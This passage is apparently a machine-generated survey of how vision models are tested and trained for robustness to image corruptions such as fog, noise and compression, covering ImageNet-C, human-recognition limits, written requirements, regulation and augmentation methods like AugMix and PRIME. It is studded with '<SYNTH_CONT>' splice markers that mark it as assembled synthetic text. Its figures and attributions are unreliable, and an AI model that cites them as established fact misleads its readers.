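| Resolution | processing | resizing, pixelation |
| Compression | processing | JPEG, video blocks |
| Colour | processing | wrong white balance |
| Brightness | processing | wrong exposure, dark corners |
| Geometry | processing | elastic distortion, rotation |
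| Weather | environment | fog, snow, frost |
| Obstruction | environment | dirt or drops on the lens |
| Sharpness and contrast | processing | low contrast, too much sharpening |
| System failures | transfer | memory faults, a damaged cable |
| Video effects | varies | flicker, dropped frames |

The scheme corrects some odd choices in ImageNet-C, such as filing brightness under weather. Becker and colleagues group it with other exposure problems instead. The scheme also reveals gaps, since ImageNet-C has no corruptions in the last two groups.

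But the groups are too coarse to serve as a specification, which has to name the individual functions. The scheme puts bad focus and motion in the same group with the same cause, though they differ, and it has no group for blur from the camera's own smoothing.

To see how the severity levels affect a model, Becker and colleagues built COCO-Degradation by applying all 59 functions at all five levels to 5,000 COCO pictures, one corruption at a time. They then tested YOLOv10-m, a detector that draws a box around each object and names it. They measured mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds the right objects and places the boxes accurately. They ran the same tests on three other detectors, YOLOv9, YOLO11 and RT-DETR, to check whether the trends depended on the detector's design.

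Functions from different collections caused very different losses at the same severity level. The ImageNet-C functions generally hurt the detector more than ARNIQA's did. Becker and colleagues attribute this to ImageNet-C being designed to stress models, while image-quality datasets were designed to show visible steps in quality. The five ARNIQA functions that changed nothing must also account for part of the gap. The simulated camera faults caused abrupt failures that neither of the other collections reproduced well.

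The elastic distortion results need separate treatment because the function moves objects within the image, but the benchmark leaves the reference boxes where they were. A detector that correctly locates a shifted object can therefore lose points.

### When the damage hides the answer

A corruption can also remove the evidence for the label. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the severities in ImageNet-C as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing". *SwordBench* leaves out severity 5 because the object often disappears. Its tests of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, show the largest accuracy losses at that level, so if people could still recognise most of the objects, leaving it out would make CLIP look more robust than it is.

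*SwordBench* bases the exclusion on how the images look, without testing people. Hu and colleagues tested people, and their results only partly agree with the exclusion. For brightness, ImageNet-C goes beyond the range in which people reliably recognise a car, so the labels of some of its images are doubtful. For Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost, people could tolerate more severe corruption than ImageNet-C contains.

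The task probably explains much of the disagreement. Participants only had to decide whether a picture contained a car. That takes less detail than telling dog breeds apart, which ImageNet also requires. The point where the label stops being reliable therefore has to be found for each task, and one rule for all corruptions at severity 5 will be too strict for some and too lax for others.

### Setting the range by what people can see

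Hu and colleagues wanted requirements that a program can check, and they used human performance to set the limits. They first needed a measure of damage that works across corruption types, because the same parameter can have opposite effects on two pictures. Brightening may make a car easier to see in a dark photograph but harder to see in a pale one.

Their measure is called visual change and combines two existing measures of image quality. VSNR estimates whether people can see any difference between two pictures, and is infinite if they can't. VIF estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. It is 1 for a perfect copy, lower for a degraded one, and above 1 if the change improves the picture. Visual change is then

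$$\Delta_v=1-\min(1,\ \mathrm{VIF})$$

unless VSNR is infinite, in which case it is 0. A brightened car in the paper scores 0.507 and a heavily blurred one scores 0.985. VIF assumes that a corruption weakens local detail and adds noise to it, so the measure does not suit rotations or other changes that move objects.

For each of eight corruptions, the team made 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet pictures that covered the full range of visual change. Participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then a pattern of noise. Five people judged each picture, which gave 80,000 answers. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph. A smaller experiment used CIFAR-10 pictures and four of the corruptions.

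The researchers sorted the answers by visual change and looked for the point where people did significantly worse than on original or barely altered pictures. They did this separately for accuracy and for consistency, meaning how often people gave an altered picture the same answer as its original.

| Corruption (ImageNet) | Limit for accuracy | Limit for consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Bad focus | 0.98 | 0.94 |
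| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shifted red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Random colour changes | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The paper's table gives the brightness limit as 0.87, but its text gives 0.80 and 0.86, so anyone reusing that limit should recalculate it from the published data. The limits also depend on the kind of image. For JPEG compression, the limit drops from 0.94 on ImageNet to 0.60 on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images. Two random subsets, each with 60% of the ImageNet images, gave results close to those of the full set, which suggests that the limits carry over to similar images. That is a fairly easy test, though, because each subset made up most of the full set.

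Each limit produces a requirement. Correctness-preservation is the rule already given for frost, applied to any corruption:

$$m(f;\ \Delta_v\le t_c)\;\ge\;m(f;\ \text{originals})$$

Here *m* is the performance measure, *f* is the model and *t_c* is the limit for accuracy. Prediction-preservation requires that the model change its answers no more often across the whole range than on the 5% of pictures with the least visual change. A developer can check this second requirement on unlabelled pictures from the actual camera. But a model that always gives the same wrong answer would pass it, so the two requirements work best together.

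### What testing models against the requirements found

Hu and colleagues tested 13 classifiers, and none met either requirement with 95% confidence. That sounds worse than it is. To pass, a model had to satisfy

$$\hat m_0-\hat m_{t_c}+1.645\,\sigma\le 0$$

where the first two terms are the estimated accuracies on original and altered pictures and σ is the uncertainty of their difference. ResNet-50 scored 99.53% on the originals and 99.08% on noisy pictures, with σ at 0.61 percentage points. With that uncertainty, it would have had to score a full point *higher* on noisy pictures than on clean ones, which means more than 100%. Larger batches would reduce σ, but a model that lost nothing at all would still nearly always fail. People got the benefit of the doubt, since their limit lies where a statistical test first detects a loss.

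The size of the losses is more informative than the verdicts. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 lost at most half a percentage point on any of the four corruptions reported. On CIFAR-10 the losses were larger, reaching 8 points for one model when the contrast was changed.

The rankings also changed, which Hu and colleagues take as evidence that existing benchmarks miss weaknesses. The CIFAR-10 model RLAT came first of seven on the benchmark's JPEG pictures but fifth for correctness-preservation, where it lost 4.8 points. Another model came second on both of those tests and last for prediction-preservation. These differences are large enough to take seriously. The ImageNet rankings under noise are unreliable because the best and worst models differ by about 0.1 points in prediction-preservation, much less than the uncertainty.

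Both requirements also average over the whole range, so a model can do well on slightly noisy pictures, do badly near the limit and still pass. The result depends on how many pictures come from each part of the range, and the team drew the parameters evenly because it had no better estimate. A developer who cares about the worst permitted fog should set a separate requirement for it.

### Whether human sight is the right limit

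Limiting the range to what people can still recognise makes sense for a system that takes over a task from people. It is also practical, because a picture that people can recognise contains enough information to answer the question. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that matching people may seem too hard for a model, but they keep the limit and suggest that training on the full range might help.

However, participants saw each image for only two tenths of a second. The limits would probably be higher if they had been allowed to look again, as a driver can. The experiment also measures the average participant, who may be worse than a trained radiologist or inspector at the task the model is meant to do.

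A machine can also sometimes see more than a person. If all the pixel values in a picture lie between 125 and 130 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, most people will see a plain grey rectangle, but a program can subtract 125, multiply by 51 and get a coarse but usable picture. Shen and colleagues found a few models that beat people slightly at particular levels of corruption, and Li and colleagues' best models matched or beat the best observers on artificial distortions. Testing such models only up to the human limit leaves useful ability untested. For synthetic corruptions, the developer knows the label from the clean original, so testing can continue past that limit. Errors there show where the model stops working, but they don't prove that a better model could have answered.

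In other cases a machine must see more than a person can. Suppose a car's makers allow it to drive in fog with β up to 0.03, at a speed from which it needs 50 metres to stop. By the fog formula, 22% of the light from a cyclist 50 metres away gets through. The detector has to find the cyclist in that fog, whether or not a human driver could. If it can't, the makers can add a different kind of sensor or make the car drive more slowly.

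The required range should therefore be based on the hazard, with human tolerance as a minimum for tasks that people now do by sight. The range cannot extend to images that lack the information the task requires. If the sensor records an area as pure black, nothing in that area distinguishes a cyclist from an empty road. For such conditions, the requirement has to cover how the system responds to the missing information, for example by slowing down or alerting the driver.

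### What a written requirement has to state

With these choices made, a requirement for a road camera might read as follows (the figures are invented):

> When fog is added to raw daylight images from camera model K, the detector shall find at least 95% of the cyclists within 50 metres that it finds in the matching clear images. Function F, version 1.2, adds the fog, with β drawn evenly from 0 to 0.03 per metre. The detector shall meet this minimum separately in each third of that range, with 95% confidence. In denser fog, the system shall report poor visibility within one second.

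This requirement specifies the task, the camera and the measure of success, because a limit found on one set of images may not apply to another. It gives the function's version and a physical parameter because a severity level means little without the code that defines it. The term "raw images" specifies the stage at which fog is added. Each third of the fog range is tested separately so that good results in thin fog don't obscure bad ones in dense fog. The allowed loss of 5% gives the statistical test a standard that a good model can meet. A requirement for several corruptions together would also have to state their order.

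Becker and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting results name the software, its severity settings, the corruption groups, the method for choosing images and the measures of damage. A requirement needs all of these and a pass mark, which their framework does not supply.

### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 and the EU AI Act ask for

ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard published in August 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. These methods prove a property mathematically over a whole range of inputs. The user has to state the property, for example that the label stays the same, and the set of inputs over which it must hold. The standard does not specify which corruptions to include or how severe they should be. To use proof software to check robustness to fog, a team must first write fog as a function with a stated range.

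Article 15 of the EU AI Act is law, but it is less specific, with no list of corruptions and no pass mark. It requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, for example through backup and fail-safe plans. Providers must state the accuracy of their systems in the instructions for use. The European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

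These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as cameras that identify people at a distance, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

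Article 15 does not apply directly to the car in the example. The Act leaves motor vehicles to the EU's separate vehicle approval rules, and the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adds rules on AI to those approval rules.

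## Choosing corruptions for a robustness benchmark

A requirement for one camera can list the corruptions that camera will face. Designers of a public benchmark can't do that, because researchers will use it on models built for many purposes. The designers still have to choose a list, and every score depends on their choice. Many have started from the list in ImageNet-C.

### What ImageNet-C contains

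Hendrycks and Dietterich sorted their 15 corruption types into four categories. For nearly every type, they gave a cause or a situation in which it occurs:

| Category | Corruption type | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | low light |
| Noise | Shot noise | light arrives in separate particles |
| Noise | Impulse noise | bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus blur | the picture is out of focus |
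| Blur | Frosted glass blur | windows or panels of frosted glass |
| Blur | Motion blur | the camera moves quickly |
| Blur | Zoom blur | the camera moves rapidly towards an object |
| Weather | Snow | snowfall blocks the view |
| Weather | Frost | ice crystals on a lens or window |
| Weather | Fog | fog hides objects |
| Weather | Brightness | daylight varies |
| Digital | Contrast | lighting and the object's colour |
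| Digital | Elastic distortion | none (it stretches or contracts small regions) |
| Digital | Pixelation | enlarging a low-resolution picture |
| Digital | JPEG compression | saving in a format that discards detail |

These reasons show that the corruptions can occur, but not how often they do, or why the 15 include frosted glass but not lens flare. The general argument for the list is its breadth. Hendrycks and Dietterich expected a method that helps against so many different corruptions to make a model more robust in general.

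Each type has five severities because the same corruption can be mild or strong. Where possible, the functions also vary the corruption at random within a severity level, as the fog function does with its clouds. The saved images also carry a second corruption, light JPEG compression. A laboratory that runs the functions in memory without this compression tests on slightly different images, so its scores are not strictly comparable with scores on the saved images.

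Researchers also need corrupted images while developing a method. The benchmark provides four extra types for this, one per category: speckle noise, which is stronger in bright areas; Gaussian blur; spatter, which imitates rain or mud on the lens; and saturation, which makes colours stronger or weaker. Some closely resemble types in the test, so the test is a weaker check of performance on unseen corruptions than it appears. For example, a method tuned on Gaussian blur will probably also do well on defocus blur.

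The rule against training on the test corruptions was stricter in an earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), which ruled out training on any of the 75 combinations of corruption type and severity. The 2019 version discourages it and says researchers should state clearly whether they did it. It allows training with other distortions, such as uniform noise, and with ordinary cropping and mirroring.

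Mu and Gilmer's experiment in *MNIST-C* (2019) shows why the rule matters. They trained a small network to read handwritten digits and tested it on 31 corruptions. Further training on every corruption except the one being tested raised average accuracy on the omitted corruption only from 90.4% to 91.7%. Including all 31 in training raised it to 98.0%. Someone who saw only the last figure would think the network could handle corruptions in general.

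### Corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet. The corruption error for type *c* is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

where *E*_{s,c} is the model's top-1 error at severity *s*. Researchers usually give the result as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 types:

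$$\mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c$$

The relative corruption error compares the accuracy that the two models lose between clean and corrupted images:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}-E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

The original paper prints this formula without the inner brackets, but its figures come out right only with them.

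For Gaussian noise, AlexNet's average error is 88.6% and ResNet-50's corruption error is 80, so ResNet-50 gets about 71% of the noisy images wrong. The noise raises ResNet-50's error by 47 percentage points, from 23.9% on clean images, and AlexNet's by 45 points, from 43.5%. ResNet-50's relative corruption error is therefore 104, slightly worse than AlexNet's, even though it labels many more noisy images correctly.

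### How the selection changes the score

ResNet-50's mCE is 76.7. Averaging its published results within each category gives quite different figures:

| Category | Mean corruption error | Mean relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Noise (3 types) | 81.7 | 106.0 |
| Blur (4) | 80.5 | 110.0 |
| Weather (4) | 69.0 | 84.8 |
| Digital (4) | 77.5 | 119.5 |
| All 15 | 76.7 | 105.0 |

The choice of corruptions can change a benchmark score more than the choice of network. ResNet-50 would have a mean corruption error (mCE) of about 82 on a benchmark with only the noise types and 69 on one with only the weather types. Replacing it with ResNeXt-50, a newer network, lowers the mCE across all the corruption types from 76.7 to 68.2.

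Even the categories are partly a matter of convention. Hendrycks and Dietterich count brightness as weather, while Wang and colleagues list it as a digital corruption. Brightness is the easiest type for ResNet-50, with a corruption error of 57, so moving it from weather to digital eliminates the gap between the two categories, and both average about 73.

The choice of corruptions can also change which model ranks higher. VGG-19 with batch normalisation has a lower (better) mCE than ResNet-18, at 81.6 against 84.7. But ResNet-18 does better on frosted glass, elastic distortion and pixelation, where it averages 87 against 91, so a benchmark with only these three corruptions would reverse the ranking.

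A narrow selection of corruptions can make a harmful method look useful. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried removing noise from every image before ResNet-50 classified it, and the mean corruption error (mCE) rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They thought the program had probably also smoothed away detail in images without noise, which cancelled the gains on noisy images and would not have shown up in a test on noise alone.

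All these averages weight every corruption type equally, because nobody knows how often each one occurs for vision models in general. For a particular camera, equal weights may be far from the actual frequencies. ResNet-50 would score 79 if the types were weighted for the indoor camera from the first section, whose degraded images are half noisy and half compressed, and 72 if they were weighted for the harbour camera, with 50% fog, 20% noise and 30% compression.

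Dividing by AlexNet's errors adds another set of weights. AlexNet misclassifies 56.5% of the brightness images and 92.3% of the impulse noise images. Reducing a model's error on brightness by one percentage point therefore lowers the mCE 1.6 times as much as the same reduction on impulse noise. These weights depend on how accurately a network from 2012 classified images with each corruption, which has little to do with how often the corruption occurs in camera images.

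Other benchmarks use different criteria for choosing corruptions. ImageNet-C-bar and LAION-C use unfamiliar ones, and some teams photograph real damage, which takes a lot of manual work. The benchmarks below base their corruptions on the geometry of the scene, the task, the kind of data, or the route an image takes to the model.

### Scene geometry: ImageNet-3DCC

ImageNet-C blurs near and far objects equally. In *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) designed corruptions that fit the three-dimensional scene. To simulate poor focus, they split an image into layers by distance and blur each layer by a different amount. For motion blur, they convert the image into a 3D point cloud, move a virtual camera past it and combine the views, so that near objects smear more than distant ones. They also use the moving camera to make short videos, which they compress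 with a video codec before keeping one frame.

Their full set has 20 corruptions. ImageNet-3DCC, the version for ImageNet, has 12, which Wang and colleagues list as two kinds of sensor noise, near and far focus, two kinds of motion blur, fog, flash, two kinds of video compression, bit errors and a reduced range of colours. The other eight are shadows, multiple light sources, four changes to the camera's view, objects hidden behind others, and changes in an object's size. These are probably missing because the original method needs a complete 3D model of the scene to produce them, and an ordinary photograph doesn't come with one. Several also change what the picture shows rather than degrade it.

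ImageNet photographs have no distance data, so Kar and colleagues estimate it with a program called MiDaS. To check whether the estimates are good enough, they corrupted 1,280 images from another dataset twice, once using true distances and once using estimated ones. A model's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.79. Its errors on their bad-focus images and on images made with Adobe After Effects, a commercial effects program, had a correlation of 0.80. That is decent evidence that their simulation matches the commercial one, but neither comparison used real out-of-focus photographs.

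To make severities comparable with ImageNet-C, the ImageNet-3DCC team adjusted each corruption function that has a counterpart there until the average SSIM matched at every level. They did not balance the types of corruption, and they say the set is not exhaustive. It omits snow, frost and ordinary JPEG compression. If every corruption counts equally, weather makes up one twelfth of the score on ImageNet-3DCC, compared with four fifteenths on ImageNet-C.

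The two benchmarks still mostly agree about which models are better. Kar and colleagues found some exceptions. ANT and AugMix, two training methods, perform about equally on ImageNet-3DCC, but ANT does better on ImageNet-C. More recent figures from *Suppress and Diversify* show the same broad agreement:

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C mCE | ImageNet-3DCC mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.7 | 76.7 | 73.2 |
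| ResNet-50, modern training | 80.7 | 66.5 | 62.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base, modern training | 84.0 | 53.6 | 53.1 |
| The same, with the paper's method | 82.9 | 50.7 | 51.8 |

These are medium-sized models, not the strongest of 2026. Wang and colleagues compared older networks with recent foundation models, trained on very large datasets, and concluded that increasing model size adds little robustness for the computing power it requires.

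### The task: COCO-C and Cityscapes-C

A driving system has to locate objects as well as classify them. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) built COCO-C from everyday scenes, Cityscapes-C from street scenes, and Pascal-C. They used different images and a different performance measure from ImageNet-C, but kept its 15 corruption types and five severities. They also rewrote the corruption functions to work on images of any size.

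Their main measure is mean performance under corruption:

$$\mathrm{mPC}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}P_{c,s}$$

Here *P*_{c,s} is the detector's average precision for corruption type *c* at severity *s*. Dividing mPC by the clean performance gives the share of that performance the detector retains under corruption. Unlike mCE, this measure uses no reference model, so a lost point of average precision counts equally under every corruption.

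The standard detector Faster R-CNN kept 50% of its clean performance on COCO-C but only 33% on Cityscapes-C, where its average precision fell from 36.4 to 12.2. Michaelis and colleagues point out that Cityscapes contains many small objects. A corruption severity that leaves a large dog in the foreground detectable may hide a pedestrian at the end of the street, so robustness on everyday pictures is a poor predictor of robustness on driving scenes.

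The 15 corruption types used by Michaelis and colleagues include frosted glass but not night or rain, even though their paper is concerned with driving. They argue that nobody can foresee every road condition, and that a broad set of unfamiliar corruptions is a useful approximation. In their separate tests on real driving images, a detector trained only on daytime images scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night. Rain made almost no difference, but many of the "rainy" images only showed wet roads. The drop at night is a good reason to include darkness in any test for road cameras.

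The amount of pixel change is a poor basis for choosing corruptions. On Pascal-C, Michaelis and colleagues found that corruptions with larger pixel changes tended to do slightly less harm, with a weak correlation of 0.45 between pixel change and surviving performance. Fog, for example, changes the whole picture but leaves many outlines intact, whereas impulse noise changes few pixels but severely impairs detection.

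More recent models still lose a lot of accuracy on corrupted images. In *Suppress and Diversify*, the detector YOLOv8s scores 46.1 on clean COCO images and 25.5 on COCO-C. The paper's training method raises the COCO-C score to 27.0 but lowers the clean score to 45.0. On Cityscapes, where the task is to label every pixel, the corruptions reduce Mask2Former's score from 79.3 to 40.8. With the training method, it scores 47.1 on the corrupted images.

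### The kind of data: handwritten digits and mango leaves

MNIST is a collection of small black-and-white pictures of handwritten digits, so not every corruption in ImageNet-C suits it. Changing the colour saturation, for example, would be meaningless. Mu and Gilmer chose 15 of 31 candidate corruptions for MNIST-C. Each had to reduce models' accuracy, leave the digit readable and be plausible outside the laboratory, and the set as a whole had to be broad.

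To judge breadth, MNIST-C trained networks on various combinations of the 31 candidate corruptions and looked at which corruptions caused similar failures. It then avoided picking several from the same group. The final list includes shot noise, motion blur, fog, rotation and stray zigzag lines. MNIST-C dropped snow, frost, defocus blur and JPEG compression, among others, but gives no separate reason for each. A simple network's accuracy fell from 99.2% on clean digits to 91.2% on MNIST-C.

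Removing near-duplicates is sensible, because three similar noise types would count noise three times in the average. The requirement that every corruption reduce accuracy is more doubtful. It keeps the benchmark difficult but excludes common corruptions that models already handle, so the average makes models look worse than they would be in use. The list also depends on which networks happened to be tested in 2019. One of the corruptions replaces the digit with its outlines, which is hard to call "plausible".

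de Andrade, dos Santos and colleagues (2025), in *From Code to Field*, took the opposite approach with photographs of mango leaves. They applied 19 corruptions, the 15 from ImageNet-C plus the four extra ones, to 4,000 pictures of healthy and diseased leaves. This makes the method easy to compare with earlier work, but the test includes snow and frost for a crop that thrives in the tropics. It also has no function for the hard shadows of other leaves, which seem much more likely in an orchard.

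Whether the label is still correct after corruption also depends on the kind of data. One of the eight classes is powdery mildew, a disease that leaves white patches. Synthetic snow or frost may hide or imitate these patches, and strong colour changes may alter other symptoms. Someone who knows the disease should check the corrupted images before counting a changed answer as an error.

The best model in the study, a small network designed for mango leaves, had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.99 under its mildest corruption and 0.23 under contrast, its worst. It also had the lowest mCE. The team calculated mCE using the errors of ResNet-101 as the baseline instead of AlexNet's, so the study's mCEs cannot be compared with those from ImageNet-C. ResNet-101 was only 68% accurate on clean leaves.

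### The route to a multimodal model

Multimodal models take images together with text, and many of the images they receive have already passed through a phone, an app and a messaging service. R-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, covers image damage along this route. According to *Robust-U1* (2026), it has multiple-choice questions, open questions and captions, each at three levels of damage.

When a model answers questions about pictures, the corruptions have to suit the question as well as the picture. Blur may leave a car recognizable but hide which way it is facing. *Robust-U1* gives an example of this kind, in which two earlier models misjudge a vehicle's direction. The paper's own model first reconstructs a clean picture and then answers correctly. Another model, BAGEL, also tries to reconstruct the picture but gets it wrong. The paper reports that its model has the best scores on R-Bench across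 all tasks and levels, with a lead that grows as the damage gets worse, though this is the developers' evaluation of their own model.

*CLEAR* (2026) introduces a competing benchmark, MMD-Bench, and argues that R-Bench supplies damaged pictures without clean originals or systematic control of severity, doesn't group corruptions by source, and mixes different visual skills in a single score. The lack of originals would be the most serious problem, because when a model wrongly answers a question about a blurred picture, nobody can tell whether the blur or the question was too hard. MMD-Bench builds on six existing benchmarks, each aimed at different skills, so that users can see which skills get worse.

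A model's score can also depend on which other models are tested. *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions* (2024) gives the best model for each corruption a score of 1 and measures the others against it. Suppose the best model answers 40% of questions about foggy pictures correctly and another answers 20% (invented figures). They score 1 and 0.5, even though the best model answered most of the questions incorrectly. If a new model then reaches 80%, their scores drop to 0.5 and 0.25 although neither model has changed.

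Newer tests often focus on one setting. *RoboStressBench* (2026), for example, covers physical disturbances in scenes where robots work. The corruptions that belong in a test depend on the setting. Repeated compression matters for a chatbot that receives forwarded photos, but hardly at all for a robot with its own camera.

### Choosing for known operating conditions

Someone who tests a particular system can improve on a general list by starting from the system's operating conditions, which are the written limits of place, weather, light and equipment within which it is meant to work. If the harbour camera has to detect small boats by day and night, from a fixed mast, and send compressed video over a radio link, its benchmark can drop zoom blur and frosted glass, keep fog and compression, and add darkness, spray on the lens and transmission errors. ImageNet-C's spatter function and the low-light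 and bit-error functions of Kar and colleagues would be a reasonable start for the three additions.

The tester should then look for duplicate corruptions, as Mu and Gilmer did, but keep any that are common or dangerous, even if current models handle them well. The test has to use pictures from the harbour instead of ImageNet photographs, because the boats may be small. Shrunken test images may also mislead, since the 2018 paper on ImageNet-C reports that results on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels do not predict robustness on larger ones.

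The results should list the clean performance and the error for every corruption type and severity, before any division by a reference model's error. A harbour master concerned mainly with fog can then look up the fog result, and someone who faces different conditions can apply different weights. If the report also gives an average, it should state the weights. When nobody has measured how often each corruption occurs, the tester can calculate the average under several plausible sets of weights and check whether the same model does best each time.

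Other people also need to be able to recreate the images. For that, they need the random seeds and the format of the saved files, as well as the code and parameters given in a written requirement. De Andrade and colleagues set a good example by listing the version of nearly every software library they used. Michaelis and colleagues had to modify the ImageNet-C functions for other image sizes, so two benchmarks with the same list of corruptions may not apply the same motion blur.

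The report ends with a list of what the test leaves out and why. For the harbour camera, the list might include lens flare, because the available function ignores the position of the sun, and fog combined with spray, because there was no time to run it. A port whose camera faces the sunset would then know to test for flare itself.

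## Choosing augmentations for robustness training

The most direct way to make a model cope with fog is to train it on foggy images. Such training may do little for corruptions that it leaves out, as Mu and Gilmer's experiment with handwritten digits showed. Researchers have therefore looked for augmentations that also help against corruptions nobody has listed. Each method relies on a guess about what those corruptions have in common:

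| Method | Alteration during training | Guess about unknown corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | blends of simple image operations | a model that ignores many varied changes will ignore new ones |
| Stylized-ImageNet | photographs repainted like paintings | they change textures more than shapes |
| DeepAugment | images sent through a damaged neural network | they are too complex for a short list of operations |
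| PRIME | random filters, warps and colour curves | a few mathematical families come close to most of them |
| Noise training | random values added to the pixels | they disturb fine detail |
| Adversarial training | the most harmful tiny change to each image | a model that is stable near an image is also stable further away |

### Mixing simple operations

*AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) searches for useful pairs of simple image operations, such as rotating, shifting and posterising (reducing the number of brightness levels). A controller program proposes pairs and gives each operation a probability and a strength. A small classifier trains with them, and the controller learns to favour proposals that lead to higher accuracy on clean validation images. Wang and colleagues describe this kind of search as computationally intensive and specific to one dataset.

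TrivialAugment, a later method, skips the search and picks one of 14 operations and one of 31 strengths at random for each image. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (Siedel, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that TrivialAugment matches or beats AutoAugment.

*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) blends several altered versions of the same image. For each training image, the program

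1. draws three random weights *w* that add up to 1;
2. builds three chains of one to three random operations and applies each chain to the original;
3. averages the three results pixel by pixel, using the weights;
4. blends this average with the original in a random proportion *m*.

$$x_{\text{mix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,\mathrm{chain}_i(x)$$

If the three chains turn a pixel value of 0.50 into 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weighted average is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.46. If *m* is 0.4, the final value is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.46 = 0.476. A long chain of operations can ruin a picture, but blending the result with milder versions and the original usually keeps the object recognisable.

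AugMix also adds a consistency loss. The program makes two different blends of each image, and the classifier returns a set of class probabilities for the original (*p*) and for each blend (*p*₁ and *p*₂). Training then minimises

$$L=-\log p(y)+\frac{\lambda}{3}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_1\|\,M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_2\|\,M)\Big],\qquad M=\frac{p+p_1+p_2}{3}$$

KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and the bracket divided by 3 is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It is zero when all three predictions agree. Suppose a two-class classifier gives "car" a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.8 and 0.4 on the blends. The divergence is about 0.11. With λ at 12, the paper's setting, it adds 1.34 to the loss, while the error on the original image adds 0.11. Training therefore strongly pushes the model to give the three versions the same answer.

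The consistency loss accounts for a large part of AugMix's benefit. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained classifiers on ImageNet-100 (every tenth class of ImageNet) and tested them on the 15 standard corruptions. Accuracy on corrupted images was 47.5% with ordinary training, 52.3% with mixing alone, and 59.3% with mixing and the consistency loss. This difference matters because software libraries may supply only the mixing. *Suppress and Diversify* used PyTorch's standard modules and reports that AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 72.8, a modest improvement that probably reflects mixing without the loss.

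Augmentations that improve clean accuracy do not always improve robustness. In the same paper, CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, raised clean accuracy from 75.7% to 76.9% but left the mCE almost unchanged, at 76.9.

### Repainted images and damaged networks

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) found that standard ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture, and might identify a cat by its fur more than by its outline. Noise and blur destroy texture first, so the team created Stylized-ImageNet, in which every photograph takes on the style of a randomly chosen painting. A neural network turns the photograph into feature maps, which record where patterns such as edges occur. The method then replaces the mean and spread of each map with those of the painting's corresponding map, and converts the maps back into a picture. The cat keeps its outline but may have brushstrokes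 instead of fur, so the classifier has to learn its shape.

Training on both stylised and ordinary images makes classifiers more robust, but the reason is less certain. *Suppress and Diversify* cites a large evaluation by Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), which found that several assumptions about classifiers' biases did not hold.

DeepAugment (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) also alters images with a neural network. It uses a network that takes in a picture and returns a similar one, such as a compression program. The method randomly alters the network's internal values, for example by setting some to zero or reversing their signs, then sends training images through it. The resulting distortions are hard to describe in a formula, which is useful because real cameras also produce effects that no simple operation imitates. The distorted images can be made once and stored. When Kireev and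 colleagues did this for CIFAR-10, accuracy on corrupted images rose from 74.6% to 85.3%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 95.1% to 94.1%.

Users of DeepAugment can't easily state what the training covered, because distortions from a randomly damaged network have no description like "rotation by up to 30 degrees" that could go into a specification.

### PRIME's mathematical families

*PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2022) replaces the list of operations with three families of random functions. One applies a random filter to the picture, which can blur or sharpen it. Another moves pixels along a smooth random warp. The third changes colours with a random curve:

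$$y=x+\sum_{n}\beta_n\sin(\pi n x)$$

The program draws the coefficients β at random. If β₁ is 0.1 and the others are 0, a pixel of 0.5 becomes 0.6, while black and white pixels stay the same. Adding terms with larger *n* makes the curve more irregular.

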